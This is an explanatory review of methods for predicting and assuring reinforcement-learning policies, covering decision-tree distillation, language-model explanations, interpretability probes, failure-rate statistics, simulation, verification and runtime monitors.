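| Exploratory runs | No. The explorer can move the agent but not the coin. |
| Generated images | Only if a model that had always seen the coin in one place could draw it in another. |
| RoCUS | Yes, provided that someone had included the coin's position among the things that vary. |
| ASQ-IT | No. The library would contain no matching clip. |
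| "Why not" questions | No. The system could produce an answer, but without running the agent in the new level. |

Viewers would at least notice ASQ-IT's failure, because the search would return no clips. But they couldn't tell whether the agent avoids such situations or the recordings never included one. One student in the debugging study tried to challenge the agent with a difficult manoeuvre, and the experimenter had to explain that the system only finds clips in which the requested events took place.

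A "why not" answer could mislead people more. The system compares the conditions in the question with episodes in which the robots completed the task, and reports what was missing. It does this even for conditions that never came up in the simulations. The word "may" in its answers refers to uncertainty about the order of tasks in the recorded episodes, not about whether the robots would behave the same way in new conditions.

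A viewer who thinks of moving the coin hardly needs a sophisticated search to find a failure. The agent missed the coin in about 41% of Armstrong and colleagues' changed levels, so a viewer who watched five of them at random would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one failure. Realising that the coin's position might matter is the difficult part, and all of these systems leave that to the viewer.

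When a search finds nothing, a system that can simulate the agent could set up the requested situation and run the policy there. ASQ-IT already needs a simulator to build its library, so it could be extended this way wherever the simulator allows such changes. The viewer would then see what the network does, at least in simulation, instead of someone's inference about it. They would also need far fewer examples than it takes to cover the whole state space, because they would ask only about situations that concern them.

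One run would still show what the policy does in only one state. The network may change its action abruptly in response to a small change, so it would be safer to run the same request twenty times with small differences in position, speed and lighting. If the car brakes in eleven runs and carries on in nine, the viewer learns that the situation they described doesn't determine what the policy does.

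## Can a rule, a description in words or a look inside the network replace examples?

A viewer can learn from a rule what a policy does in states that no clip has shown, but only if the rule describes the policy accurately. An ordinary neural network isn't made of rules, so researchers either fit rules to its behaviour after training or train a policy that consists of rules from the start.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

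A *decision tree* is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the current state. The answers lead from the top of the tree to a *leaf*, which gives an action. Each route to a leaf is a rule, such as "if loaded, and the square on the right is dry, go right". The questions and leaves are called *nodes*.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed VIPER, a prominent algorithm for building a tree that copies a trained network. Researchers call this kind of copying *distillation*. It works as follows:

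1. The network controls the machine for several runs, and the program records every state together with the network's action.
2. The program draws a training set from these records. The larger the gap between the best and worst action values in a state, the more often that state appears in the set.
3. A standard algorithm builds a tree from the training set.
4. The tree controls the machine for the next runs. The program records the states the tree reaches and what the network would have done in them, and adds these to the earlier records.
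5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps the best tree.

Step 4 comes from DAgger, the remedy for compounding errors in imitation learning. Step 2 uses the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. The delivery robot's gap was 12 beside the stairwell and 5 at the lift, so VIPER would draw the stairwell 2.4 times as often as the lift. A small tree can't copy everything the network does, and this weighting makes it copy the network most closely where mistakes do the most harm.

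For the game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that got the maximum score, as the network did. DAgger without VIPER's weighting needed 7,967 nodes. Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart took only 3 nodes, one for a question and two for actions. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

A person can look up an action in any of these trees, but can't keep a large one in mind, such as the Pong tree with its 384 questions and 385 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this distinction about VIPER's trees, noting that people can always trace the conditions that led to an action but can't do a deep tree's computations themselves. Someone working beside a robot has no time to trace those conditions. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a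 computer could check, and size matters less for that.

### What 99% fidelity leaves open

A distilled tree helps people predict the network only where the two agree. *Fidelity* measures how often they choose the same action, averaged over a stated set of states:

fidelity = Σ d(s) × [1 if tree and network agree in s, otherwise 0]

Here d(s) is the weight of state s, and the weights add up to 1. They usually come from recorded runs, so states that don't appear in those runs have a weight of zero.

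Suppose a machine has a million possible states and its recorded runs pass through 10,000 of them. The tree agrees with the network in 9,900 of these, so its fidelity is 99% if all 10,000 have equal weight. Over the full million, its fidelity could be anywhere from 0.99%, if it disagrees with the network in every other state, to 99.99%, if it agrees in all of them. The recorded runs are compatible with both extremes, so the coverage problem returns. The tree gives an answer for every state, but the runs provide evidence for only 1% of those answers.

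Developers can compare a decision tree with the network it approximates in far more states than a person could watch, including unusual ones chosen on purpose, but they still have to decide which states to try.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee similar results, even in familiar states. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example much like this one. A robot starts in the middle of a long corridor. The network moves it left 99 times and then down through a door, where it earns 100 points. A tree with the single rule "go left" agrees with the network in 99 of these 100 states, but the robot misses the door and earns nothing. A tree with the single rule "go right" disagrees almost everywhere, but the robot reaches another door and earns nearly as many points. VIPER's weighting would favour the second tree, which is sensible if the tree will be used as a controller but bad if it is meant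 to show which way the original robot will go.

A tree can also have faults that its network lacks. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in their test games. A program that searched for mistakes then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball, a mistake the original network didn't make. Anyone who studied the tree to understand the network would have expected the network to share this fault, and the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

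They repaired the tree by adding a question at the top. Once the repaired tree controls the paddle, it is the policy, so its fidelity to the old network no longer matters. But a distilled tree performs poorly when no tree approximates the network well, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes.

### Training the tree itself

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that avoids the copying step by training a tree directly with reinforcement learning. This is difficult because training improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment to one of the tree's yes-or-no questions usually changes no answers. The tree gives definite answers when the agent acts, but SYMPOL calculates the adjustments as if the answers changed gradually. A neural network estimates future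 rewards during training, but the tree alone chooses the actions.

This tree is the policy itself, so its rules hold in every state, including unfamiliar ones. However, using a tree lowers the score on some tasks. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| MountainCar (drive out of a valley) | 95 | 94 | 96 |
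| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Pendulum (hold a pendulum upright) | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 241 | −57 | −150 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, compared with 291.6 for these distilled trees, so they were easier to read, and they also performed better on three of the five tasks. In LunarLander, however, the network scored far higher than both kinds of tree. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may not be ideal for physical systems. Each question in a tree compares one number with a threshold, so approximating a rule that depends on a combination, such as tilt plus twice the sideways speed, takes a long series of questions. Trees do better when the state consists of distinct objects. On one grid with a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL's tree scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

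Another grid task shows why being able to read such a tree is useful. The tree consistently solved the training task, in which the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Marton and colleagues read the tree and found that the agent followed the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and didn't step into lava. It had not learned to go around lava or to look for the goal. When they then moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Other policies, including networks, failed in the same way, but nobody could have found the problem by reading the networks' weights. The researchers retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random places, and the new tree included rules for recognising the goal and moving to it.

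In CoinRun, a viewer had to think of moving the coin before any clip could reveal the agent's mistake, but here the mistake was visible without running the agent anywhere new. Clips also leave the viewer unsure why a case is missing, such as how a car treats pedestrians outside a crosswalk. With a complete tree, the viewer can check whether any question concerns pedestrians. If none does, and nothing else in the tree's inputs reveals them, the policy can't respond to them.

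This is only one case, though. The people who found the mistake had designed the method, and the grid exists to test for mistakes of this kind. They didn't check whether anyone else would have noticed the mistake in the tree.

The tree was also readable because its questions concerned named objects in the nine squares around the agent. A question about the brightness of one pixel in a camera image would be just as precise but would mean nothing to a reader. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, although the network had worked from the screen. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) lists images and text among the inputs that tree-based models handle poorly. A robot with a camera would normally need another network to turn the images into objects first. If that network failed to detect a pedestrian, the robot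 would do the wrong thing even though the tree had followed its rules correctly.

### Drawing where a run is heading

A tree gives the next action but not what follows. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a policy as an *abstracted policy graph*. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability that the agent moves from one group to another. A reader can follow the arrows to see the likely course of a run, or notice a loop in which the agent might get stuck.

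Their algorithm starts with recorded steps from training and discards those in which the finished policy would act differently. It sorts the remaining states by action, then keeps splitting the groups. Each possible split uses a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the robot is loaded, and the algorithm scores the feature by

importance = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average expected rewards of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. It splits on the feature with the largest importance, ignoring any minus sign, and stops when every feature is below a chosen threshold.

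If the delivery robot is loaded in half of the states in which it moves right, and being loaded raises the expected reward by 10 points, the importance of being loaded is 10 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 5. This is above a threshold of 1, so the algorithm separates loaded from empty states. If a person is standing nearby in 1% of the states, and this lowers the expected reward by 9 points, the importance is only 9 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.9, so the algorithm leaves these states in the same group as the others. If the robot usually stops at the next step when a person is near, the graph will show this only as a small probability of stopping, without the reason. Rare situations can therefore disappear from the graph even when they matter a great deal.

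The graph is also less useful for predicting an action in a new state. It is divided first by action, so the reader has to find out what the policy does in that state before looking up the right group.

### Putting a policy into words

Most people would rather read a sentence than a chart. Hayes and Shah (2017) built one of the earlier systems that describe a robot's policy in words. An operator lists the relevant variables and functions. The system then learns a model of the robot's behaviour and uses it to fill in sentence templates. For the delivery robot, it might produce "I go right when I am loaded and the next square is dry."

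Templates limit what a system can express, so Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the explanation (*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*). They first distil the policy into a decision tree with DAgger. To explain the action chosen in a given state, they take only the questions and answers on the path to that action, convert them into text, and give the text to the language model with a description of the task and some examples.

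The questions along the route can show what an agent is trying to do. In one task, an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues people across 20 rooms. One engineer searches every room before clearing anything, while another clears rubble as soon as it finds some. If rubble is in view but the route contains only questions about unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably searching.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the language model GPT-4 could predict each agent's next action from explanations it had written itself. They compared explanations based on the tree, on a sample of the agent's past actions, and on neither. A "distant" goal is more than one step away. In an "ambiguous" state, both kinds of agent would act alike now but differently at the next step. Each figure covers 20 states.

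| Agent and situation | From the tree | From past actions | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, distant goal | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Searcher, goal one step away | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Searcher, ambiguous | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Rescuer, distant goal | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescuer, goal one step away | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescuer, ambiguous | 85% | 80% | 80% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to treat rescuing people as every agent's goal. This was correct for rescuers but not for searchers, much as people's expectations were wrong for the Pac-Man agent that tried to lose. Even a sample of the searcher's actions didn't correct the error.

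The 40% shows how local these explanations are. If the agent is about to reach its goal, the route through the tree usually covers only that goal and not what the agent will do afterwards. A third type of agent followed a fixed patrol and ignored everything else. GPT-4 identified the patrol in 80% of cases when given the tree and 5% when given past actions, but it predicted the next move better from past actions (65% against 40%). From those, it had identified that the agent mostly went north and south, but not why.

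In one study, 29 university students predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They did significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations from past actions, or the bare route in template form. The odds of a correct answer were 4 to 18 times as high, although the paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which comparison. Explanations by a human expert gave no significant advantage, but the study could have missed a moderate one because it had so few participants.

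The students predicted better with the tree-based explanations than with those based on past actions, but they didn't prefer them. Some liked an explanation they knew didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. The students also couldn't reliably tell when the language model had made something up, so a fluent false explanation may be more dangerous than a confusing clip.

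All the agents in these tests followed hand-written programs with clear strategies, so Zhang and colleagues knew the correct explanation. A tree can probably represent such programs much more accurately than it can represent a high-capacity network. An explanation of a real network can be wrong because the tree misrepresents the network or because the language model misrepresents the tree.

An explanation can also show a state in which the agent would have taken the action the user expected. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained a model to generate such states. In their study, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed something, and had to identify the cause. Those who saw the generated states understood the agent significantly better. But a generated state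 is itself a prediction, so it would be worth putting the agent in that state to check whether it acts as expected.

### Looking inside the network

Trees and descriptions imitate the network's behavior from outside. Another option is to study its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-finding networks. When the cheese isn't in its usual corner of the maze, this network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high activations followed the cheese when the researchers moved it.

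To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. The network's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often made the network head for the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

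This is strong evidence that the network represents where the cheese is and that this affects its route. But the edits gave only partial control over that route. Mini and colleagues measured the average probability, per step, that the network would go straight to a chosen square. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the chance of taking ten steps without a detour is under 3%. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

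The channels also don't reveal whether the network will choose the cheese or the corner in a new maze. Mini and colleagues predicted this from behaviour instead. They ran the network in about 5,000 mazes and fitted a simple formula based on three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the junction to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. It predicted the choice correctly in 82.4% of new mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall attracts the network more than the length of the route would suggest. A few clips would hardly have revealed this, and knowing it helps predict the choice in mazes that nobody has run, although more than one prediction in six is still wrong.

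Other researchers have looked for whole plans inside a network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. It used *probes*, small models that estimate a particular fact from a network's activations, such as the direction from which the agent will later step onto each square. The predicted steps tended to form connected paths that extended to the end of the episode, and the network developed these paths gradually.

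With such a probe, a viewer could give the agent a new puzzle and see its planned route before it moved. That would be valuable for a machine that is dangerous to try out. In a simulator, letting the agent play would be simpler. Like a distilled tree, a probe is a fitted model and may be accurate only in states similar to those used to fit it.

Findings like these don't necessarily transfer to other tasks. The researchers found little evidence of the concept that had worked in Sokoban when they studied an agent of the same type that had learned a small version of Pac-Man. They had to try other concepts before one worked, and the agent didn't seem to plan to any fixed point. They describe these results as very preliminary. Understanding a new robot from its internals would probably require repeating much of the research.

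### Teaching grandmasters one concept at a time

The network's internals can also help people choose better examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network had learned to represent many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

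AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible moves and replies. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that the search preferred with worse lines from the same position. They then looked for a list of numbers, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point compared, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations in the preferred and worse lines. Multiplying v by the activations gives a score for how strongly a concept is present. They chose v to depend on as few activations as possible, so that it would capture one concept instead of a mixture.

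Many such lists would be useless to a human player, so the researchers filtered them twice. They kept a concept only if studying positions that exemplified it helped another AI agent play similar positions, which suggests that examples can teach it. The concept also had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In a comparison of 17,184 positions, AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations in the network's final layers than grandmasters' games did, which gives some support to this second filter.

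For each remaining concept, they found several positions in which the best plan relied on it. In one, White has a strong attack against Black's weakened king, and most players would continue by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

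The grandmasters tried to find the best moves in such positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and the researchers compared their performance before and after. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that all four improved. Their comments also suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans. The study had only four players and no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. The results are evidence that such teaching is possible, but they don't show how well it works.

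Examples had several advantages in the AlphaZero study that they lacked in most of the robot studies. The grandmasters already understood nearly everything on the board, and each set of positions had to convey only one new idea. The natural move was often wrong, so AlphaZero's choice gave them a reason to revise their beliefs. The researchers had also tested the concepts on a machine learner first. But the grandmasters learned to use an idea themselves, which is easier than predicting AlphaZero's move in any position. Positions chosen to teach AlphaZero's strengths also wouldn't show where it blunders.

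Words would have been a poor substitute for the positions. Schut and colleagues found the concepts difficult to name without oversimplifying them. They could describe the one behind the queen's retreat only roughly, as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board. That description would hardly help a player decide when to retreat the queen.

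## What can be promised about states nobody has looked at?

A person who can't learn what a policy does in every state may still want to know how often it will fail. Testers can find an upper limit for the failure rate by running the policy many times and counting the failures, without understanding the network.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a robot fails in a share p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

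(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, as Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

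| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The confidence level describes the method. A machine whose true failure rate is above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record.

The number of runs needed to support a given limit on the failure rate doesn't depend on how complicated the states are. Three hundred clean runs support the same limit for a robot on a grid and a car with six cameras, whereas covering a smooth steering policy with six numbers per state took 244 million examples. However, the limit doesn't predict any particular action. It may also be less reassuring than it looks, since a robot that fails in 1% of its runs and makes 100 deliveries a day will fail at least once on 63% of days.

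The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so the delivery robot's identical runs from a single starting square would count as only one. Runs can also fail to be independent in less obvious ways. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot did them without a break.

The runs must also be a random sample. A seller whose robot fails half the time can collect ten perfect clips from a few dozen runs. Even honest selection makes the sample non-random, so clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or SCOT can't serve as a safety record. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the count of runs starts again from zero.

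### Use that the tests never sampled

Suppose the robot passes 300 random tests in quiet corridors, but 5% of its deliveries will take place among crowds of visitors. The 1% limit applies only to the quiet 95%. For the rest, the tests allow any failure rate up to 100%, so the overall rate could be as high as

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

If crowds make up 5% of use but the tests cover only quiet corridors, a million clean runs would only lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 5%. A sample of 300 runs drawn from real use would include about 15 with crowds. Calculating the bound also requires knowing the crowds' share of use, which is usually unknown.

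A policy's success rate under one set of conditions can be a very poor guide to its success rate under another. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested a two-armed robot that cleans up spills. It succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with the white towel and short blue mug used in its training, but in only 28% of 50 trials with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug.

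### How many trials do robots get?

Most published robot policies have had far too few trials to put a useful limit on their failure rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 did not report how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that gave a number of trials for each task or condition, the median was 15 and the most common number was 10. Ten successes out of ten still allow a failure rate as high as 26%.

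The uncertainty is also large when some runs fail. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 25 successes in 30 attempts at assembling a gear, with a 95% interval of 66% to 93%. Abuelsamen calculates that narrowing such an interval to 10 percentage points on either side takes about 100 trials.

Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 trials of each policy. A person usually has to put everything back in place after each trial, so many researchers would like to stop as soon as one policy is clearly ahead. But if they check an ordinary statistical test after every trial, they will too often mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that allows for repeated checking and needs up to 32% fewer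 trials than earlier tests of this kind. With it, researchers could have stopped after about 20 trials per policy in a comparison where one policy folded towels successfully 92% of the time and the other 56%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the number of trials further by scoring how much of the task the robot completed.

Policies that perform similarly are still hard to rank. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed results from RoboArena, where several institutions test the same general-purpose policies on real robots. After 5,106 runs of seven policies, its method could identify the worst and second worst but couldn't separate the other five. The ranking method on RoboArena's leaderboard put all seven in order, but changed that order as more data came in.

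A buyer should also be careful with the success rates. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used 50 real and 200 simulated runs for nearly every combination of task, policy and condition, which is unusually thorough. But the researchers deliberately made the tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time, and they warn that changing the difficulty can easily raise or lower the absolute rates. The results are good evidence for comparing training methods, but not for estimating how often a robot would fail in someone's kitchen.

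### Can simulated runs replace real ones?

A simulator can produce thousands of runs overnight, so the rule of three could give a very low upper limit on the failure rate in simulation. Whether that limit applies to the real machine depends on how accurately the simulator models it.

In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automatically turn videos of real robots into simulated scenes. They tested six policies in about a hundred scenes and collected 8,749 judgements from people who watched two policies attempt the same task and chose the better one. All six policies did worse when the researchers changed the background or moved the objects. Every policy also scored much higher in four scenes from an earlier benchmark than in 70 scenes the researchers built from the same collection of videos.

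They compared simulation with reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three of the policies. Two succeeded in both simulation and reality, and the third failed in both. That is encouraging but provides very little evidence about the other scenes.

Other researchers train a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera will see after each action, and let the policy act inside its predictions. Reports of how well these models match reality differ enormously:

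| World model tested in | Policies | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* (2026) | 8 general-purpose | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) | 6 general-purpose | 0.983 |
| *AnyRank*, towel folding, after extra training | on one task | 0.89 |
| *AnyRank*, RoboArena | 6 general-purpose | 0.05 |

Both the models and the sets of policies differ between rows. The six policies in the last row were close in real performance, with average scores from 0.35 to 0.46. A seventh scored 0.05, and including one such obvious failure can produce a high correlation even if the model can't rank the others. In the second row, the world model received each policy's sequence of actions and only had to predict the outcome, so the experiment didn't test how the policy would respond to the model's own images.

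Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real success rates wouldn't establish the real failure rate. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation but 60%, 50% and 40% of the time in reality, the correlation is 1. Simulated success rates do tend to be too high. The world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were, and scores in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly too high. However, Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in only 6 of 50 simulated runs but 47 of 50 real ones.

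World models also face states they were not trained on. The second of those two projects took its 20 starting positions per task from its simulator's training states, so the good match there does not show how well the simulator would do from other states. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model may misjudge a policy that visits new states. Simulation is therefore least reliable in the states where real trials are also missing.

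Badithela and colleagues use simulated results only to decide how to spend real trials. A bad simulator then wastes some trials but doesn't invalidate the ranking. This seems the right role for simulation as long as nobody can say where the simulator is wrong.

### Searching for failures

Random tests are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a car fails only when each of six numbers falls within a particular 1% of its range, only one state in 10¹² causes a failure, and a million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a failure.

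A search program looks for such states on purpose. The tester defines a score, such as the shortest distance between the delivery robot and the stairwell during a run. The program simulates a run, slightly changes the starting position or the mud, and keeps changes that lower the score. If the score reaches zero, the program has found conditions in which the robot falls. Unlike the searches for informative clips, this search doesn't need to balance how extreme a run is against how common it is.

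The score has to guide the program toward failures. If the robot passes the stairs at a safe distance on every floor except one, where it drives straight at them, the scores from the other floors don't help the program find that one. Neural networks can fail this abruptly.

A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that there is nothing to find, as the new attacks on KataGo's defences showed.

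When a search finds a failure, that failure is certainly possible, at least in the simulator, but it may hardly ever occur. To estimate how often it occurs, a tester can stage the conditions that lead to it many times and then correct for their rarity. Suppose crowds block the corridor in one delivery out of 1,000, and the robot fails in 40 of 200 staged crowds. Crowds then cause a failure in about 0.2 × 0.001 of deliveries, or one in 5,000. A tester running ordinary deliveries would need around 5,000 runs to see one such failure.

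### Proving a claim about every state in a region

*Formal verification* is the only one of these methods that can cover states nobody has tried. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the output, and tries to prove that the claim holds for every input in the region. For a car, the claim might be "whenever the obstacle is 5 to 10 metres ahead and slightly to the right, the network steers left".

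The simplest method passes whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units each compute max(0, x), and the steering is the first unit minus the second. The steering is always 0, but each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so a verifier that treats the units separately can only bound the steering between −1 and 1.

It can prove a tighter bound by splitting the region. If it divides the range of x into ten pieces, the two units differ by at most 0.1 within each piece, and ten checks prove that the steering stays between −0.1 and 0.1. The proof covers every value of x, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. But the number of checks grows quickly with the number of inputs, and dividing each of six inputs into ten pieces requires a million checks.

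Exact methods use the fact that a unit like max(0, x) is either off or passes its input on unchanged. Once the on–off state of every unit is fixed, the network is a weighted sum, which is easy to check. However, Septon and colleagues' driving network has 512 such units, which gives 2⁵¹² on–off combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Good verifiers can rule out most of them at once, particularly if the region being checked is small.

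What a verifier can prove depends on the network and the size of the input region. For example, researchers proved claims about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units, over wide ranges of distance and speed. Verifiers can also handle much larger networks that classify images, but the region is then usually limited to tiny changes in the brightness of one picture. Nobody knows how to write down the region "all images that contain a pedestrian", so no one can use a verifier to prove that a self-driving car brakes for all of them.

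Proving that the delivery robot never reaches the stairs requires a claim about the whole run, not just one action. The verifier starts with a region of possible positions, computes a region that contains every position the robot could reach after one step, and repeats this. Each region has to be slightly too large so that it leaves out no reachable position, and the excess accumulates until the region may include the stairs even if the robot would never go there. The proof also relies on equations for how the robot moves. If the floor is wet and the wheels slip, the equations are wrong and the proof no longer applies to the robot.

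Small decision trees are much easier to verify, but a proof about a distilled tree applies only if the tree itself controls the machine.

### Can people tell what has been proved?

Someone who relies on a proof has to understand the claim it proves, called the *specification*, even if they never look at the network. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that a specification can itself be wrong. "The robot never enters the stairwell" is true of a robot that never moves. Adding "and it reaches the destination within 60 seconds" rules out a motionless robot, but still allows the robot to arrive without the parcel.

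Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people notice such gaps. They gave 62 people specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were written in *signal temporal logic*, which expresses rules such as "always stay at least two squares from a red player" or "reach the flag at some time before step 20". Participants had to say whether every plan that followed the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow it.

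Participants were right 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Whether they saw the formula, an English version or a decision tree made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. They also tended to approve specifications. They were mostly right about those that guaranteed a win and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. Wrongly approving a machine is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting it. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped there.

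The 13 participants who knew formal methods did better on average but were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. None of them had practised on this game, and an engineer who checks similar specifications every week might do much better. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and none had tested the claim on people.

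The task was hard partly because people had to consider every possible plan. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those data and found higher accuracy than when people had to consider every plan, but people again did worse on runs that broke the formula.

Some later work tries to make specifications easier to read. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) splits a long formula into levels. In a survey of 25 people with technical backgrounds, respondents answered faster and more accurately with the split version. But the researchers excluded people who did badly on the questions, so the result is weak evidence about readers who find logic difficult. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502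 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a program that generates examples satisfying a formula. The program often produced an example that the formula should have excluded, which showed the researchers that the formula needed correcting. They found this useful despite being trained logicians.

Siu and colleagues also recommend showing example runs next to a specification. Examples may work better here than as a summary of a network, because the viewer already has the rule instead of having to guess it from a few runs. The viewer then looks for a run that satisfies the rule but shouldn't be allowed.

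### Alarms for unfamiliar states

A *runtime monitor* checks the machine's state while it works and raises an alarm when that state looks unlike the training states. One kind compares the network's internal activity with its activity during training, much as Witty and colleagues did for the Amidar agents. Another runs several networks trained from different random starts and raises an alarm when they output conflicting actions.

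A tester can control the rate of false alarms without knowing anything about unfamiliar states. The monitor gives every state a strangeness score, and the tester records the highest score in each of 99 familiar runs. The tester then sets the alarm to sound at any score above the highest of these 99. A new familiar run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 runs, so it has at most a 1% chance of ranking first and setting off the alarm.

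No such calculation exists for missed alarms. A tester can stage crowds, spills and glare and count how many the monitor catches, but the result applies only to crowds, spills and glare. Suppose it catches 80% of unfamiliar runs and has a 1% false-alarm rate:

| In 1,000 runs | If 5% are unfamiliar | If 0.1% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 40 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 9.5 | 10 |
| Missed | 10 | 0.2 |

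When unfamiliar situations are rare, more than nine alarms in ten are false, and an operator may learn to ignore them.

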